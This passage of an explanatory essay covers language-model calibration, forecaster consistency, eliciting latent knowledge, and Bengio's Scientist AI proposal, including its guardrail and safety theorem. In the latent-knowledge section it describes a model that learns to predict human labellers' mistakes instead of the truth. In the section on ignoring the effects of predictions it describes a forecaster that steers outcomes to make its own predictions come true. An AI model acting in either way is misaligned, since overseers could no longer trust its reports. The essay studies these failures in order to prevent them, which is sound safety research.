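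After preference training, the probability a model assigns to an answer shows how strongly it favours giving that answer, which is no longer the same as its credence that the answer is true. The model may still be able to express a credence in words, such as "70% sure", especially if its developers rewarded accurate statements of confidence. So the GPT-4 result doesn't establish that preference training destroys a model's ability to estimate its own uncertainty, and a measurement of one model from 2023 is a poor guide to models trained by current methods. Anyone testing a newer model should measure its answer probabilities and its stated confidence separately.

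### Are good forecasters coherent?

Forecasting real events is a demanding test of a truth-tracking reward, because nobody can look up the answers in advance. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model with 14 billion weights on prediction-market questions, with relevant news headlines in the prompt. The model was at least as accurate as OpenAI's o1 and much better calibrated. Its training signal was even noisier than the users' choices in the flight task, since each question had only one outcome and nobody knew the correct probability. The result shows that a model can learn useful probabilities from noisy outcomes, but it doesn't show that the model arrives at them by updating as Bayes' rule requires.

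Coherence is easier to test because a tester doesn't have to wait for the events. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and colleagues asked models logically related questions and calculated how much a trader could earn from contradictions between the answers, as in a Dutch book. Models whose forecasts were more consistent also tended to have better Brier scores.

That correlation makes consistency a useful early sign of quality, but neither property guarantees the other. A forecaster that gives every event and its negation 50% passes the simplest consistency check, but its forecasts don't help predict which events will happen. An accurate forecaster can also be slightly incoherent. Removing a small incoherence barely improves the Brier score, so a developer who selected models by that score might never notice the problem.

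Forecasting success is even weaker evidence of how a model updates. A model that copied current prediction market prices would have a good Brier score, and its forecasts would move sensibly as news arrived, but the traders would have done all the updating.

A tester could check whether a model conditionalizes by first asking it for a conditional forecast. Suppose the model gives an interest-rate cut a probability of 0.4, and a probability of 0.7 if inflation has fallen. The tester then starts a new conversation with the same background information, adds that inflation has fallen, and asks for the probability of a cut. Conditionalization requires an answer of 0.7. If the model answers 0.6, it has made only two thirds of the required change. Yet if 0.7 is the true probability, the error raises the model's expected Brier penalty only from 0.21 to 0.22, a difference that would take thousands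 of resolved questions to detect.

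## Can a model be trained to report the Bayesian posterior itself?

A language model learns mostly from text that people wrote. Some researchers want to train a model to report the posterior for any statement, including statements nobody will ever check. To do this, they have to separate how likely people are to write a claim from how likely the claim is to be true.

### Predicting text and judging truth

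Suppose a town's mint closed in 1905, but of a hundred articles that mention the year, ninety give 1895 and only ten give 1905. A model trained on these articles gets the lowest log loss by giving "1895" a probability of 0.9 whenever an article is about to name the year. This is a perfectly calibrated forecast of the text. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that a language model's probabilities describe how a text will continue and don't measure whether a claim in it is true.

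A Bayesian who wanted to know when the mint closed would ask where the articles got their dates. Suppose she considers only these two years and starts with credence 0.5 in each. She finds that the ninety articles copied a guidebook that gets 60% of such dates right, and the ten copied the town's ledger, which gets 95% right, so she has two pieces of evidence rather than a hundred. The guidebook multiplies the odds on 1895 by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the ledger multiplies them by 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053. The final odds are 0.079, which gives her a credence of 0.073 in 1895.

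Her answer depends heavily on how she models the authors. If she had treated the articles as independent, each with a 60% chance of being right, the eighty extra articles for 1895 would have multiplied the odds by 1.5⁸⁰, or more than a hundred trillion.

| Method | Probability given to 1895 |
|---|---|
| Predicting what the next article will say | 0.90 |
| Bayes' rule, treating the articles as independent | almost 1 |
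| Bayes' rule, tracing the articles to two sources | 0.073 |

A good text predictor may also learn which sources are reliable, if this helps it predict what different authors will write. But no prompt is sure to bring that knowledge out. Even when a document begins "The true date is", the best prediction is whatever its likely author would write next, whether or not it is true.

### The problem of latent knowledge

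Developers could fine-tune the model on correct answers, but people have to supply those answers. In a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the resulting problem eliciting latent knowledge. A model may learn to report what is true, or what a person would judge to be true. Both policies give the same answers to every question that people can check correctly, so developers can't use those questions to tell which one the model has learned. The policies give different answers to questions that are too hard for people or that would fool them.

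Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Suppose people label 10,000 answers and get 1% of them wrong in predictable ways. A model that reports the truth and allows for a 1% error rate has a total log loss of about 560 nats (just over 800 bits) on these labels. A model that also predicts the mistakes has a loss near zero. With a prior that halves for each extra bit of complexity, a Bayesian learner would prefer the truthful policy only if the mistake-predicting policy were over 800 bits more complex. The difference in complexity may be much smaller for a network already trained on human text, because it has already learned some of what it needs to imitate human judgment. More labels of the same kind would strengthen the evidence for the mistake-predicting policy.

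Training on resolved forecasts avoids this problem because the labels come from actual outcomes. But it works only for questions that events eventually settle, and many important questions, such as whether a person is lying, may never be.

### Marking who said what

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different kind of system, called Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, launched the nonprofit LawZero to develop it. His main aim is a safe system, one that makes predictions without pursuing goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal version, in which a network called the Predictor learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language.

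The first step, epistemic contextualization, rewrites each item in the training data as either a fact or a communication act, which records that a named source said something at a certain time and place. Only direct measurements, program outputs, and proven results appear as facts. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's website made a claim about the Earth, but would not state the claim itself as a fact. Text that makes no claim, such as "Hello!", also becomes a true statement when it is recorded as something a person said.

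In the mint example, the Predictor's training data would include ninety records of the form "this article stated that the mint closed in 1895", but nothing marking "the mint closed in 1895" as a fact. That statement becomes a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that may help to explain the records. A second network, the Explainer, generates latent statements that might explain each record. If the record is of someone making a claim, these must include the statement that the claim is true. The Predictor assigns credences to the latent statements, and training adjusts the credences according to how well the statements explain the data.

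Sorting the records requires judgment. Bengio and colleagues class scientific theories that people have communicated as communication acts, yet they give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, and LawZero's essay does the same with "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". A sorting mistake could do serious harm, because further conditionalizing can't undo it. Bengio and colleagues accept that rare errors will occur and recommend checks on data quality. They specify what contextualization must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it.

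### The posterior as the target

The next step is to choose a prior over causal models, which are programs that describe how each fact depends on others. Shorter programs get more probability. Conditioning this prior on the marked records gives a posterior for every statement. The Predictor's training loss must be zero at that posterior and positive everywhere else.

In the flight experiments, a program could calculate the Bayesian answer and the model could copy it. No program can calculate the posterior over all the statements people might ask about, so training has to approach it by removing inconsistencies. Suppose the Predictor gives a credence of 0.9 to "the ninety articles copied one guidebook". It gives 1895 a credence of 0.073 if they did and almost 1 if all the articles were independent. Assuming these are the only two cases, its credence in 1895 should be

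0.9 × 0.073 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.17

If the Predictor answers 0.60 when asked directly, training can penalise the mismatch without anyone knowing when the mint closed.

A network's credences could be consistent with each other and still wrong about the guidebook, so the loss must also tie them to the data and the chosen prior tightly enough that only the posterior minimizes it. The 2026 paper states this requirement but doesn't give a complete loss function.

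After training, the Predictor can answer in a single pass, as in amortised inference, or more slowly, by averaging over several sets of latent statements that the Explainer generates. A user can read the statements, which may show why the system gives a low probability to a popular claim.

### Training that ignores the effects of predictions

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts of events that the forecaster can't influence. If she can influence them, it also rewards her for making them predictable, because the expected log loss of an honest forecast is zero when the outcome is certain and positive otherwise. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then plays badly on purpose.

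Bengio and colleagues therefore require consequence invariance, meaning that the effects of the Predictor's answers can't influence its training. Developers fix the dataset before training starts. They can't reward the Predictor for what happened after it gave an answer, or choose between versions of it on that basis. If people later observe the effects, they may add them to the data for a new training run as ordinary records.

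The Predictor can still estimate the effects of its answers by treating the publication of a forecast as an action. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast of failure is low, but a high forecast would cause a panic and raise the chance to 90%. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would then both be correct if published. The scaffold, a separate program with explicit rules that people can audit, chooses between them and might choose the one with less predicted harm.

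The paper also defines consequence invariance mathematically, based on swapping futures that are equally probable under the prior. In one example, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and any published forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 makes itself true. Swapping up and down leaves the problem unchanged, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that gives "up" a probability of 0.6 when the number is −3 must give "down" 0.6 when it is 3. It can't steer the number to 5 from both −3 and 3, because it would have to push upwards at both. It could still steer the number to 0, because that requires pushing up at −3 and down at 3, which the symmetry allows. The protection therefore depends on the problem having the right symmetries, and Bengio and colleagues don't analyse how often real problems have them.

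Before the scaffold releases an answer, it uses the Predictor as a guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor gives a probability of 55%. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to an outcome the designers have marked as harmful. The scaffold compares this risk with the risk of giving no answer and withholds the figure.

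### What the safety theorem proves

The paper's central theorem is about the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if its answers, even after the guardrail has filtered them, would raise the log odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit compared with giving no answers at all. The theorem groups possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are random, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every stage of training,

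probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Within each band, the share of dangerous Predictors after training is at most C × R. The overall probability is an average of these shares, so it is also at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the chance as extremely small under clearly stated conditions, but the theorem doesn't give a number. The paper argues that C is small because training never uses the consequences of answers, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. It argues that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a mental-health chatbot could harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors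 made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

That number is tiny mostly because of the independence assumption, which the theorem doesn't need. One simple rule, such as "gradual harm to a user's mental health is always improbable", would cause all 10,000 errors at once. If one Predictor in a million within a band followed that rule, R would be at least one in a million, however many errors the harm required. Networks with random weights are often strongly biased toward simple functions, so errors with a common cause are a real concern. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of rarity can break down if harmful errors lie along directions that take up much of a band's volume.

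They also say that neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could search for dangerous Predictors within a band. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove the claim. Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for Pythia 31M implies that random sampling is infeasible for large networks at low loss.

The theorem measures danger by the Bayesian posterior instead of by what would happen. If the data don't reveal a hazard, an honest Predictor could cause harm and still count as safe. Even a perfect copy of the posterior is safe only if its guardrail works over a series of answers, which the paper has to assume. For instance, if 1,000 answers each added 0.01 to the log odds of harm, the odds would rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

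A separate argument about accuracy assumes, rather than shows, that training makes the Predictor converge to the posterior on the questions people ask it. If it does, the Predictor will rarely be confident when the posterior doesn't justify it. For example, if it gives a statement a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90, the two differ by more than 0.05, and convergence makes gaps that large rare.

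### Objections and replies

One objection is that the system's answers depend on a prior that someone has to choose. The guidebook and ledger that lower a Bayesian's probability from 0.5 to 0.073 would lower it only to 0.42 if it started at 0.9. Bengio and colleagues reply that the prior should be broad and neutral, and that preferring short descriptions comes close to this, though which descriptions are short again depends on the choice of language. They call the posterior honest because no goal affects it, but accept that it can be wrong if the data are insufficient or the prior is bad. They also assume that at least one causal model in the prior is correct, which avoids the problem Anna had with the 65% coin.

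Scale is another difficulty, because exact inference is intractable in general. The paper limits its accuracy claims to cases with enough data and computation, and recommends that the system leave a safety margin or withhold its answer when its approximation might be poor. The right margin depends on how far the Predictor is from the posterior, and nobody can measure that distance directly when the posterior can't be calculated. Bengio and colleagues leave to future work an estimator of this error that could inform safety decisions.

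The objection closest to the latent-knowledge problem is that unobserved statements may not keep their intended meaning. The training data doesn't directly show whether "the mint closed in 1895" is true, so the network might come to interpret the statement as "careful historians would conclude that the mint closed in 1895". Bengio and colleagues reply that a statement's role in explaining many records fixes its meaning. The same words have to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements, and a hidden second meaning would usually make the explanation longer and less consistent.

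That reply is convincing where measurements often contradict what people say, because "true" and "what experts would conclude" then predict different records. In a field with few measurements, the two may fit the records equally well, and the network has to generalize the meaning of "true" from other fields. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption for researchers to test. They also say their design only partly solves the latent-knowledge problem, since a network might hold beliefs that it can't express in words. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argued that such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. His argument depends on the system's statements meaning what its users think they mean.

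Cost and timing are more disputed. Bengio said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that honesty requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data. According to a summary by the interviewer, Wiblin, Bengio believes that Scientist AI need not cost more than existing designs and that developers could build it in stages. Critics reply that frontier models are improving so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

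The cost looks harder to avoid in the formal paper. Its Predictor doesn't start from an existing language model, so LawZero would have to pay for the initial training again. LawZero had $30 million and over a dozen researchers at its launch, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to fund training at the scale of the leading models. He also said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the system it monitors, so a small demonstration wouldn't protect people from the most capable systems.

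*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, argues that even a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as AI agents. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't cover people misusing an honest Predictor or developers building agents on top of one.

### Experiments so far

Experiments so far have tested at most parts of the idea. Bengio and colleagues cite 2022 work by Tristan Deleu and colleagues as an early implementation of posterior training. Deleu and colleagues trained networks to approximate a posterior over causal structures (which variables directly influence which others). This task is much narrower than approximating a posterior over statements in ordinary language, and it doesn't involve deciding whom to believe.

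In an experiment described on LawZero's *Research* page, researchers switched off some of a language model's activations, or added random noise to them, while it read a particular sentence. Models with 8 to 32 billion weights could easily identify which sentence was affected. This may help researchers find out whether a model can detect that it is in training, but it doesn't test contextualization or the accuracy of a posterior.

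Filbry and colleagues provide indirect support, concluding that language models with suitable tools can already perform complex belief updating. But those models were trained in the ordinary way, and in ProteinWorld the prompts supplied the prior and the likelihoods. A Scientist AI would have to learn from its records how reliable each source is and what its unobserved statements mean.

Bengio and colleagues suggest testing a trained Predictor with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a claim or about someone making it. They also suggest checking that its answers stay the same when questions are paraphrased or translated. As a first comparison that requires fewer resources, they suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on marked data.

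A more direct test could use an invented world with many mints, guidebooks and ledgers, in which a program stores every date and how often each source is right. Researchers would train one network on the marked records and another on the plain text, giving both measured dates for only some towns. They could compare both networks with the exact posterior for the other towns. If the first network followed the majority of articles about those towns, or treated copies as independent evidence, it would have failed to learn the posterior even in a world simple enough for researchers to calculate it.
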